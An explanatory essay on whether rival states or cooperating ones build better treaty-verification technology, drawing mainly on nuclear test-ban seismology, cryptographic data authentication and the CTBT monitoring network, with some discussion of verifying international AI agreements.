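# Do adversarial rivalries produce better safety verification technology than cooperation?

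## What verification technology is, and what would make it better

Verification technology is the instruments and procedures one party uses to check whether another is complying with a rule or agreement. Most familiar examples come from arms control, such as seismographs that register underground bomb tests, satellites that photograph missile fields, and inspectors who enter a factory with a short list of things they may measure. More recent proposals concern artificial intelligence (AI), where one government might want to know how many specialized chips another country's data centers hold, or what the owners are training on them.

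History supports both the view that states build better verification tools as rivals and the view that they build better ones as partners. The United States and the Soviet Union paid for many of the best-known tools during the Cold War because neither would take the other's word. Yet many of those tools became usable in treaties only after the two sides had done some work together. American reconnaissance satellites first photographed the Soviet Union successfully in August 1960, and The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts that both governments ran such satellites for over a decade without discussing them in public. Satellites entered a treaty only in 1972, when each side promised in the SALT I agreements not to interfere with the other's. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also required each side to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that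 the other could count what was inside by satellite. The cameras were rival-built, meaning that one side had developed them alone to watch an adversary, but this count depended on help from the side being watched.

### How one party checks another

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analyzing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. An expert panel used nearly the same definition in the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), adding that an obligation can come from a Security Council decision as well as from a treaty. Both definitions include a judgment about compliance, which a government or an agency makes. UNIDIR uses a separate term, monitoring, for collecting information, as a seismograph does.

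In practice, verification consists of declaring, observing, comparing and challenging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear safeguards combine all four. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) take measurements on site, check the layout of facilities, and compare what they find with the declared accounts. They can also investigate tips from intelligence agencies about undeclared buildings, though some agreements make this much easier than others.

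A declaration can mislead by giving a wrong figure for a known site or by leaving a site out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* uses the standard terms for what the IAEA checks, correctness and completeness. The agency's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspections were under way. Better instruments at the declared sites would not have helped much in finding the undeclared ones.

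National technical means are the methods a state uses to monitor another without entering its territory, such as satellites and distant seismographs. The term is also a euphemism for intelligence gathering in general, and UNIDIR notes that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. An on-site inspection is a visit to a declared or suspected site by inspectors from the other side or a neutral body. Some visits are scheduled and others come at short notice. A party requests a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation, so the request implies an accusation.

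The same division applies to AI. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can study satellite images, power consumption or customs records by itself. It needs the host's permission to inspect a data center, and rules about chip design before chips can report their own location or use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that more access can often substitute for them. This complicates any ranking of tools, because an inspector without special equipment inside a data center may learn more than a very good sensor outside it.

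Verification technology is only one part of an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU (2026)*, a paper on tracking AI chips, distinguishes the rules, the institution that enforces them, and the technical mechanisms that check compliance. An agreement can collapse even if its instruments work perfectly, because a state that does not mind getting caught will cheat anyway. Under UNIDIR's standard, the instruments need only a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

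### What "adversarial" can mean

The word "adversarial" is confusing here because people use it to describe rivalry between the parties, a way of designing tools, and a way of using them.

Rivalry is a political relationship, like the one between Washington and Moscow in 1960, but it is not always clear which states are rivals. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including some between states on fairly good terms, reasoning that an ally can become a competitor or an enemy.

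Adversarial design means building a tool on the assumption that the monitored party will try to cheat. Wasil and colleagues make this assumption explicit and ask how a government might get around each method, for example by putting a data center underground or pumping its heat into a lake. Adversarial design doesn't require hostility. A company's auditors look for fraud in its accounts even though the company pays them to do it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* combines deep suspicion with a cooperative purpose. It proposes a gateway device that would tap the traffic between a data center and the outside world and store it for later checking. The design is meant to produce a record that both sides can trust, without needing a processor that both sides trust.

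Verification technology can also be put to hostile use. A photograph that confirms the number of bombers at an airfield also helps anyone who plans to attack it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* acknowledges in its impact statement that someone could use verification mechanisms to cause harm, and that research on verification could guide people trying to evade it.

Partners sometimes design tools to resist cheating too, so a tool that resists cheating is not by itself evidence that rivalry produces better verification technology. The case for rivalry also has to show something more, such as that rivals spent money nobody would otherwise have spent, or that they looked for a trick only a real enemy would have thought to look for.

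### Four tests of a better tool

The most obvious way to judge a verification tool is by how small a violation it can detect, how soon, and how often it raises a false alarm. Baker reviewed nonproliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans, and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system of each kind. Those systems also caught the few known serious attempts at cheating. However, the record would look just as clean if some violations had never been discovered.

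Verification also depends on interpreting data fairly, which a sensitive instrument doesn't guarantee. Kai-Henrik Barth writes that in the late 1950s, Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about what their instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to read the data. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) found in *The politics of verification* that technical arguments served political ends in the test ban talks of the 1980s. A Princeton University (2026) seminar suggests that the problem has continued since the Cold War. At the seminar, the seismologist Paul Richards was due to discuss what happens when policy makers are hostile to a conclusion that the technical community strongly holds.

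Verification technology also works better when the side under observation accepts it. Every party would like to see a lot and reveal little, but UNIDIR points out that arms control is usually reciprocal, so a government that asks for intrusive checks has to accept them at home. Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets (the transparency-security trade-off), so designers sometimes weaken an instrument on purpose. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors could X-ray missile canisters, but only at a resolution that revealed the type of missile and hid the details of its design. Even inspection rights that every party has accepted may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention authorizes challenge inspections, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, nobody has ever carried one out.

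The last test is transfer, which happens when a tool built to watch a rival is used to prevent harm to people in general. Sharing a tool is not transfer if its purpose stays the same. In the 1990s the United States let United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq use a U-2 spy plane, but they still used it to look for forbidden weapons. A military sensor that came to be used to warn the public of a natural disaster would count as transfer.

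An invented example shows how a technology can do well on one test and worse on another. Suppose two neighboring countries agree to keep no more than forty tanks each at the depots near their border. One offers to install a video camera at the other's gate. The camera would count tanks almost perfectly, but the host refuses it because it would also show how many tanks have to be towed away. The host accepts a pressure plate under the road instead, which records only that something heavy has crossed it. Fifty heavy crossings in a week might mean tanks or gravel trucks, and each defense ministry will be tempted to interpret them as it expected to. The plate is therefore easier to accept than the camera, but it is worse at detection and harder to interpret fairly. It would also pass the test of transfer if the highway department later used it for something it wasn't built for, such as keeping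 overloaded trucks off a weak bridge.

### Three views of where good tools come from

The case for rivalry is that a state that fears cheating will spend heavily on verification, look for the other side's methods of evasion and keep improving its instruments. When states later cooperate, they mostly use technology they had already funded because they distrusted each other.

The view that rivalry produces better verification technology is largely pieced together from cases. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace new American and Soviet work on seismic instruments, from about 1960, partly to the need for information about foreign bomb tests. They also point to disappointment that seismology had failed to support a comprehensive test ban, a motive that is not purely one of rivalry. An article for the Lowy Institute argues that spying from space has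 made the world more peaceful. It cites a study by the same authors of military disputes from 1950 to 2010, in which countries with that ability were less likely to be attacked. Both sources describe benefits that followed from states watching each other, but showing that partners would have built worse technology requires a comparison.

The case for joint development is that both the inspecting side and the inspected side have to trust the instruments used to verify a treaty. The surest way to earn that trust is for the two sides to design or test the instruments together.

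UNIDIR expects cooperative verification to build more trust than unilateral verification, because it gives the parties things to do together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* weighs the risks of cooperation in four areas of AI safety work and finds that verification mechanisms may be well suited to cooperation. These claims are about trust and the safety of working together. Only the cases can show whether jointly built instruments also detect more.

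A more skeptical view is that whether rivals or partners build the tool matters less than what the technology exposes and what politics will allow. Both will fail if no check can prove compliance without revealing too much, and either might succeed if an easy check exists.

This view is the most clearly stated in print of the three. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to assure compliance but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for agreement. Vaynman adds in her book that domestic upheaval in a hostile country makes its intentions harder to guess, which can make a deal with intrusive monitoring worth the risk. All three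 works explain when states reach agreements and what form the agreements take, so extending them to the quality of verification instruments is again an inference.

### The main dates

In July 1958 scientists from East and West met at the Conference of Experts in Geneva to discuss whether instruments could police a ban on nuclear tests. Five years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and SALT I followed in 1972. According to Van der Vink and Paine, Washington and Moscow spent 1982 to 1990 renegotiating the verification of two treaties on nuclear explosions, which they had observed since 1977 without ratifying. They also signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and START I in 1991. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dates from 1996 and has never entered into force, although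 it has a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations. By 2023 researchers such as Baker were drawing on this record for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that they also agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Neither arrangement lets one government check what the other is doing.

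## The case for rivalry: how suspicion paid for seismic test detection

Before 1960, national support for pure seismology in the United States was about $0.7 million a year. According to Richards and Zavales, only a few tens of institutions worldwide practiced the science. They kept their records on paper, outsiders rarely saw them, and no instrument could register both strong and weak signals. There were some networks of matching stations, but according to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, separate groups of seismologists had set them up more or less independently. Then the American government needed to know whether the Soviet Union could secretly test bombs underground, and within a few years it was spending about thirty times the earlier amount on seismology.

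Seismic test detection is probably the best single case for the view that rivalry produces better verification technology. Earthquakes had always killed people, but American seismologists received money on this scale to study them only once their government had a rival that might cheat.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest is the P-wave, which travels through the Earth's deep interior much as sound travels through air. If several stations record when it arrives, a seismologist can work out roughly where it began. Identifying the cause is harder, because about ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as large as those from a bomb with a yield (explosive energy) of 1.7 kilotons (kt), or 1,700 tons of TNT.

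In 1958, the only method experts accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing toward some stations and pulling away from others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. One clear downward first movement would therefore rule out a bomb.

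This worked badly in practice because the ground is never still. P-waves often grow gradually out of the background noise, so nobody can tell whether the trace first went up or down. Western experts also pointed out that anyone could easily make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires at a station to reverse the direction on the record. They refused to depend on stations that the suspected country staffed.

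The method that eventually succeeded compares two kinds of seismic wave. Body waves, which include P-waves, pass through the Earth. Surface waves travel along its surface, and those that reach distant stations typically take about twenty seconds per cycle. Explosions produce weak surface waves for their size, so seismologists calculate one magnitude from an event's body waves (mb) and another from its surface waves (Ms), then look for events whose Ms is unusually low for their mb.

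An American nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the earthquake's surface waves would have been more than a hundred times larger. The gap is usually smaller. In results from Nevada in 1971, it averaged 0.8 units, or a factor of about six, but the explosions and earthquakes still formed separate groups below mb 4.

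Most events can be identified without comparing Ms with mb. Richards and Zavales cite work on events of mb 4.5 and above, in which seismologists could dismiss 90 percent as earthquakes because they were more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out to sea. They could classify the rest by comparing Ms with mb. Seismologists published important early results on surface waves in 1963, too late to help the diplomats who settled that year for a treaty that didn't ban underground tests.

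### From one explosion to a worldwide network

In 1958 the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, a 1.7 kt test that the United States carried out in Nevada on September 19, 1957. The distance at which seismographs had detected it was disputed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb program, announced a maximum of 250 miles (about 400 km). After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska. But that record contained many other signals of similar size within 24 hours, so someone who did not know when Rainier had gone off would have had trouble identifying its signal.

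The Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva in July and August 1958, therefore had to design a global network largely by extrapolation. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts (monitoring stations), spaced to pick up the sound of atmospheric tests, and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests.

The Americans asked two young physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, to calculate how many stations it would take to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more. Latter and Brown required a readable first motion at five stations, and calculated that this would take about 650 stations worldwide. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships to listen for tests in the air and the sea. He expected this network to identify 90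 percent of events at 5 kt and above. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his proposal.

The agreement was in trouble within five months. In October 1958 the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada as part of the Hardtack II test series. In January its negotiators told the Soviet side that first motion was harder to read, and that far more earthquakes resembled a bomb of a given size, than the experts had assumed. They now believed that Penney's network would reach its 90 percent mark at about 20 kt, four times the yield he had expected. Later data showed that some American estimates of earthquake numbers were much too high, but they caused alarm in 1959.

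President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to look for improvements. Its March 1959 report recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones. The panel also proposed installing modern equipment at 100 to 200 existing stations around the world and researching the placement of instruments in deep boreholes. It outlined a budget of about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experiments with underground explosions.

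On September 2, 1959, the Department of Defense began the program that became Project Vela and assigned it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), an office for experimental military technology. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists Vela's goals as detecting smaller explosions, identifying them reliably and developing techniques for on-site inspection. Vela also paid for satellites, but its seismic work produced useful results quickly. Researchers found that putting a seismometer in a deep borehole improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten. Filtering the combined signals of many surface seismometers also helped considerably.

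The government planned to detect Soviet tests with seven small arrays (groups of linked seismometers) inside the United States, built to the Geneva specifications. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, appeared able to detect a 1 kt explosion more than 2,000 miles away, but it could not reliably identify explosions below about 5 kt.

Vela also paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN), which followed from Berkner's advice about existing stations. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed the same kind of instruments at each station. Richards and Zavales put the network at about 125 stations, while *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* counts about 115 at its peak in the early 1970s. The network's engineers tuned the instruments to pick up surface waves from very small events, which made the network suitable for comparing Ms with mb. On October 11, 1961,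 when the network was still new, six of its stations and one in Sweden detected the first Soviet underground nuclear test.

### Did the money follow the fear?

The government appropriated and spent what the Berkner Panel had recommended for seismology. According to the National Research Council, the program spent $202 million on seismology before 1970, or nearly $20 million a year. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* says that the Department of Defense increased funding for seismological research more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Part of the increase paid for equipment, since the $202 million includes installing and running arrays, while the earlier $0.7 million a year supported pure seismology.

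For the years after 1969 there are annual figures for ARPA's seismic research and array development. They are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | $ million | Year | $ million | Year | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | 1976 | 12 | 1982 | 18 |
| 1971 | 20 | 1977 | 11 | 1983 | 18 |
| 1972 | 19 | 1978 | 9 | 1984 | 14 |
| 1973 | 12 | 1979 | 8 | 1985 | 14 |
| 1974 | 10 | 1980 | 11 | 1986 | 15 |
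| 1975 | 9 | 1981 | 15 | 1987 | 16 |

At first glance, the budget rose and fell with fear of the Soviet Union, as it would if that fear determined spending. Spending shrank during the détente of the 1970s and reached its lowest point in 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year, and by 1982 spending had more than doubled.

The details of the budget fit this explanation less well. The largest cut came in 1971, a year before the SALT I agreements, and the budget fell again in 1984, when relations were still very bad. Inflation also made the recovery weaker than it looks. American consumer prices were about two and a half times as high in 1982 as in 1970, so $18 million in 1982 bought well under half of what $20 million had bought in 1971.

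A more mundane explanation is that arrays are expensive and don't have to be built every year. The National Research Council mentions large expenses before 1970 for installing and operating several of them, and says that after 1983 a growing share of ARPA's budget went to new regional arrays and a computer center. Universities received a fairly steady $6 million or so a year until 1983, so on these figures most of the swings before then were in spending on equipment and development.

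Treaties also had an influence, because each new limit on testing required more precise monitoring. Yet funding in the years just after the 1974 treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kt, was among the lowest in the table. The table has eighteen annual figures, with one long fall and one partial recovery, which is too little data to separate these explanations.

The period after the Soviet collapse supports the rivalry view somewhat better. American agencies spent about $12 million a year on basic and applied research by outside groups in 1995 and 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, signed in September 1996, increased the need for monitoring, yet the National Research Council found that this research faced a cut of about 27 percent. It warned that unstable funding would drive the best researchers into other fields. But the Department of Energy had its own monitoring research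 program that year, with $11.6 million for seismic methods at the national laboratories. The US government still funded detection after it lost its main rival, but it gave universities and private companies less.

### Inventing a way to cheat

The case for rivalry also rests on the search for ways an opponent might cheat. In April 1958 a panel advising Eisenhower, led by the physicist Hans Bethe, reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, along with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions down to 1 or 2 kt. Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist who opposed a test ban, objected that the panel had completely ignored deliberate evasion. Critics of the Geneva conference soon made the same complaint about its report.

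Barth writes that scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, took up the problem at Teller's suggestion. They included Albert Latter, whose brother Richard had helped to calculate the 650 stations. Their solution, called cavity decoupling, was to set off the bomb in a very large underground cavity. In a normal underground test, much of the energy melts and deforms the surrounding rock, which produces strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside, so the rock flexes and springs back without permanent damage and the signal is much weaker.

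Latter calculated that decoupling could weaken the signal as much as 300-fold. A 300 kt bomb, twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, might then look like a 1 kt bomb. The Berkner Panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely.

Latter and Bethe presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva in late 1959, though Bethe supported a test ban. He recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", since it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a huge scale. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to get around it. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, at first refused to discuss the theory. One of his experts then argued that a cavity would barely affect the signal, and another argued that it might strengthen it.

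The histories differ on how this ended. Richards and Zavales say the Soviet scientists eventually admitted that the theory was valid but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. Barth says they rejected it as speculation. Soviet researchers did set off chemical explosions in cavities in Kirghizia in 1960 to study the effect.

A joint project would have been unlikely to produce this idea. Scientists trying to reach an agreement had little reason to look for the flaw that might wreck it, but a good monitoring system needed someone to look for it. The rivalry behind the discovery, however, was partly inside the United States, between the test ban's supporters and opponents. Teller's side also had a reason to make the flaw seem as large as possible.

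Actual explosions gave much smaller reductions than Latter's maximum. Project Cowboy, a series of American chemical explosions in salt around the start of 1960, confirmed that decoupling worked, but it reduced the seismic signal by a factor of less than 300. In 1966 the United States fired Sterling, a 0.38 kt nuclear explosion, in a cavity that an earlier bomb had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that scientists had predicted a factor of about 125 and measured about 72.

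Larger explosions are harder to hide. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kt in a cavity about 74 meters across at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling gave a reduction in the seismic signal by a factor of 50 to 65, but distant stations measured a factor of only 12 to 15, partly because the explosion was too large for the cavity to decouple it fully.

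Digging the cavity is a serious obstacle. To fully muffle a 5 kt explosion in salt, a country needs a spherical cavity about 73 meters across and about 900 meters down. It could make the cavity with another bomb, but that bomb would have to be 14 to 20 times as powerful as the hidden test. The muffling also works less well at high frequencies, which modern instruments record. The National Research Council concluded that hidden tests of 1 to 10 kt, with signals reduced by a factor of 50 to 100, were not credible for the countries that most worried Washington.

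The same report described the lack of data on decoupling as surprising, given that people had cited it for fifty years as one of the main obstacles to verifying a ban. The United States prioritized and funded nuclear decoupling experiments only at very small yields. Rivalry therefore did much more to raise concern about decoupling than to fund research into how serious the problem was.

### What Washington had by the late 1960s

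Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the capability Washington wanted in 1963 for verifying a complete test ban. It reached that level even though the worldwide system of control posts recommended by the Geneva conference was never built.

They also find that the largest improvements came after the arms control talks of 1958 to 1963, from the practical work of monitoring other countries' weapons tests. The 1963 treaty moved most testing underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week, which gave seismologists a steady supply of explosions to study. Even the treaty's critics helped sustain the funding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, made better monitoring one of their four conditions for supporting ratification. This is strong evidence for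 the rivalry view, because the tools improved while the American and Soviet governments were testing weapons as rivals and had no seismic stations on each other's soil.

But the same history suggests that cooperation could have produced better monitoring. Richards and Zavales estimate that the Geneva network would have monitored events down to about magnitude 3, roughly a tenfold improvement on the magnitude 4 that Washington had wanted. The difference comes largely from where the stations are. Seismic signals are strongest within about 1,000 km of an explosion. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 km they are weak or missing, because a layer deep in the upper mantle spreads the waves out, and beyond that they are strong again. Suspicion led to funding for excellent instruments, but it also kept them out of the Soviet Union, so the United States relied mostly on signals from beyond 2,000 km.

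### Does military research usually pay off like this?

Seismology might be a lucky case, so broader evidence on military research is useful. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and individual firms in France. They used predicted changes in defense research to isolate the effect of public funding, because governments may give research money to industries that are already doing well, which would make the spending look more effective than it is. They found that defense research led to more private research and faster productivity growth.

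Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found little evidence that defense research produces lasting productivity gains within 15 years. They classified every major postwar change in the research budgets of five American agencies and tracked productivity afterward. Nondefense research earned returns of 140 to 210 percent, with clear productivity gains after 8 to 15 years. They suggest that secrecy may limit the wider benefits of defense research, and that much of the money goes to developing products rather than to basic science.

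The space race is a more direct test of what rivalry produces, and Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, found only modest economic effects. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the skills a space program needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had those skills. They compared these with other industries and places from 1947 to 1992.

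In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor and Whalley said that the favored industries grew by 35 to 50 percent but that the benefits did not spread to neighboring counties or to other local industries. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents of output, far less than the $1.60 they estimated in their 2023 working paper. Kantor's explanation is that the moon program sped up existing ideas without necessarily adding new knowledge.

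These findings don't apply neatly to Vela. Fieldhouse and Mertens count NASA as nondefense, although it grew out of competition with the Soviet Union, so their comparison does not separate rivalry from other motives. Vela was defense spending, but much of it funded university research and a network whose records were open to other scientists. Those conditions are close to the ones under which Fieldhouse and Mertens would expect public research to spread. Rivalry may explain why a government funds research, but the wider benefits depend more on what research it funds and whether it keeps the results secret.

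### The stations that stood on friendly soil

One objection to treating the WWSSN as a product of rivalry is that it required a great deal of cooperation. Most of its stations were outside the United States and could not be installed without the host countries' consent. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* says they covered most of the non-communist world. The program also set up a center in Washington to copy and distribute the records, and the National Academies report that American and foreign investigators soon used the network more than any other in seismological research.

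This narrows the claim about money but doesn't undermine it. The Soviet Union hosted none of the stations and its scientists did not help design the network, so the two rivals did not build it jointly. The United States bought the seismographs because it suspected one country, but it could place most of them abroad only because it had good relations with many others. Coverage also had a gap where the friendly countries ended. Richards and Zavales note that the network would have needed more stations to improve detection in Eurasia, where the Soviet Union was testing its bombs.

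## The case for joint development: instruments both sides can trust

The United States needed Soviet permission to fill the Eurasian gap in its seismic network. Soviet guards would have stood around each seismograph and a Soviet cable would have carried its data out, so American officials had little reason to trust the data. Soviet officials worried that an American instrument buried near a weapons site might record more than ground motion.

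A spy satellite only has to satisfy the government that owns it, but an instrument on another country's territory also has to satisfy the host government, and perhaps other countries that must decide whether to believe an accusation. In its strongest form, the resulting argument for joint development is that a tool adds nothing to safety until the monitored party has helped to build or test it.

### Two suspicions about one box

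Inspectors want authentication, the assurance that nobody has rigged the instrument or its data. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) applies the term to the hardware and software and to the readings, which must come from the right equipment at the right time and reach the inspector unaltered. The host wants certification, the assurance that the instrument reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues expect a host to insist on a formal certification process before it allows any sensor near a warhead (*Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

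The obvious way for each side to gain trust in an inspection device makes it harder for the other side to trust it. If the inspectors bring a device from home, the host will want to take it apart in private, and the inspectors can't tell what has changed afterward. If the host supplies the device, the inspectors will want to take it home and examine it, but the host may refuse once the device has measured something secret.

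Random selection partly solves this problem. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes proposals from test ban research in which one side would make several devices and the other would dismantle a sample. If a supplier delivers ten devices, one of them rigged, and the other side dismantles nine at random, the rigged device has a one in ten chance of escaping inspection. But the inspectors have to know what should be inside, so the two sides need to agree on a design beforehand.

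### Data the host can read but not forge

The mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked on the data half of the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. His original case was a seismic station that one country would install on another's territory to police a test ban. Protecting the sensor was fairly simple. In a design Anderson describes, engineers would put seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and surround it with concrete. The seismometers would record the vibrations from any attempt to dig them out.

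The data still had to cross the host's territory, at around 100 million bits a day, and the host could replace the record of a bomb with a record showing no explosion. Ordinary encryption would prevent that, but it would also stop the host from reading what was leaving the country, so Simmons wanted messages that the host could read but not forge.

His solution used a cipher with two keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by sixteen zeros. The station encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host holds the decryption key, so it can read each message before passing it on and check that it contains only what the two sides agreed. But the host can't encrypt a message of its own, and a 64-bit block it made up would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something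 ending in sixteen zeros. Older ciphers used the same key for encrypting and decrypting, so the host could be given the key only after the message had been sent, and had to trust the other side until it received the key.

A government caught cheating might still claim that an official had defected with the key and forged the evidence. According to Anderson, the designers addressed this by having the package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it.

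Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, linked two or more of these channels so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. No party had to keep any data secret from the others. A forgery would escape detection only if every party took part in it, and an outside arbiter could check the result. After nearly two decades of work, Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he had assumed from the start that a sound sensor already existed and that any cheating would happen in the data.

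### The signature that could carry a secret

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. In Anderson's account, trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report a single bit, missile or no missile, with a digital signature that the Americans could not forge.

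The Americans had to be sure that no other information was sent with that bit. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify any one of the silos, because ten bits can represent 1,024 numbers. Simmons found that the signature could carry these extra bits. In his simplest example, the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and messages made with either one decrypt correctly with the host's key. An accomplice who knows both keys can tell which one the sender used, and so receives a hidden 0 or 1.

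Some later signature schemes make this easier because they mix a random number into every signature. A rigged device can try random numbers until the signature contains the ten bits it is meant to send, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. Anderson recommends schemes that give the device no choice of number.

The history of the plan is somewhat uncertain. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells Simmons's account, in which the plan was dropped because of its cost and the National Security Agency thought the flaw would be easy to prevent. One reader of the blog doubted that the missiles were Minutemen. But the flaw is real, and computer scientists have since found similar hidden channels in many other systems.

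In ScienceBlogs' version, the experts had all approved the protocol before Simmons saw it. He found the flaw by thinking like an enemy, much as Albert Latter did with decoupling. The United States was the host in this plan, so its own missiles were at risk and it had the strongest motive to find out what the sensor might leak. The discovery is therefore good evidence for letting the monitored side test the tool, though it may look like evidence for rivalry.

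### From a committee to a worldwide network

Seismologists from rival countries were by then working on a system together. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Governments on both sides of the Cold War appointed its members. The group's job was to work out what a network could do, and it left diplomats to decide whether to ban tests.

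The Group of Scientific Experts ran three worldwide technical tests. In 1984 more than thirty countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times and sizes of waves, over the weather services' communications system. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings of the ground's motion, and experimental data centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analyzed them. In the third test, which began in January 1995, stations sent data continuously to a single prototype center near Washington. That test was still running when diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

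The treaty's International Monitoring System grew out of this work. Its plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and about 300 of the stations now operate:

| Type of station | Planned number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Sends ground-motion data continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Sends ground-motion data on request |
| Infrasound | 60 | Listens for very low sounds in the air |
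| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Listens for explosions in the ocean |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Samples the air for radioactive material |

The 170 seismic stations match the upper end of the range of land posts William Penney proposed in 1958. The plan puts about thirty monitoring stations of various types in Russia.

Several safeguards protect the data. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended two-key authentication at all critical stations, which suits a treaty with many members because any of them can check a signature without being able to forge one. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes locked vaults or cabinets with switches that report an intrusion. Analysts also watch for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the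 rest of the network. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that many stations overlap in coverage, so a host that falsified one record would risk being contradicted by the others.

In 2012 the National Research Council judged that the network's seismic stations could detect explosions well below 1 kt anywhere in the world, unless the tester muffled them. More than twenty stations recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield of less than 1 kt, even though the network was far from complete.

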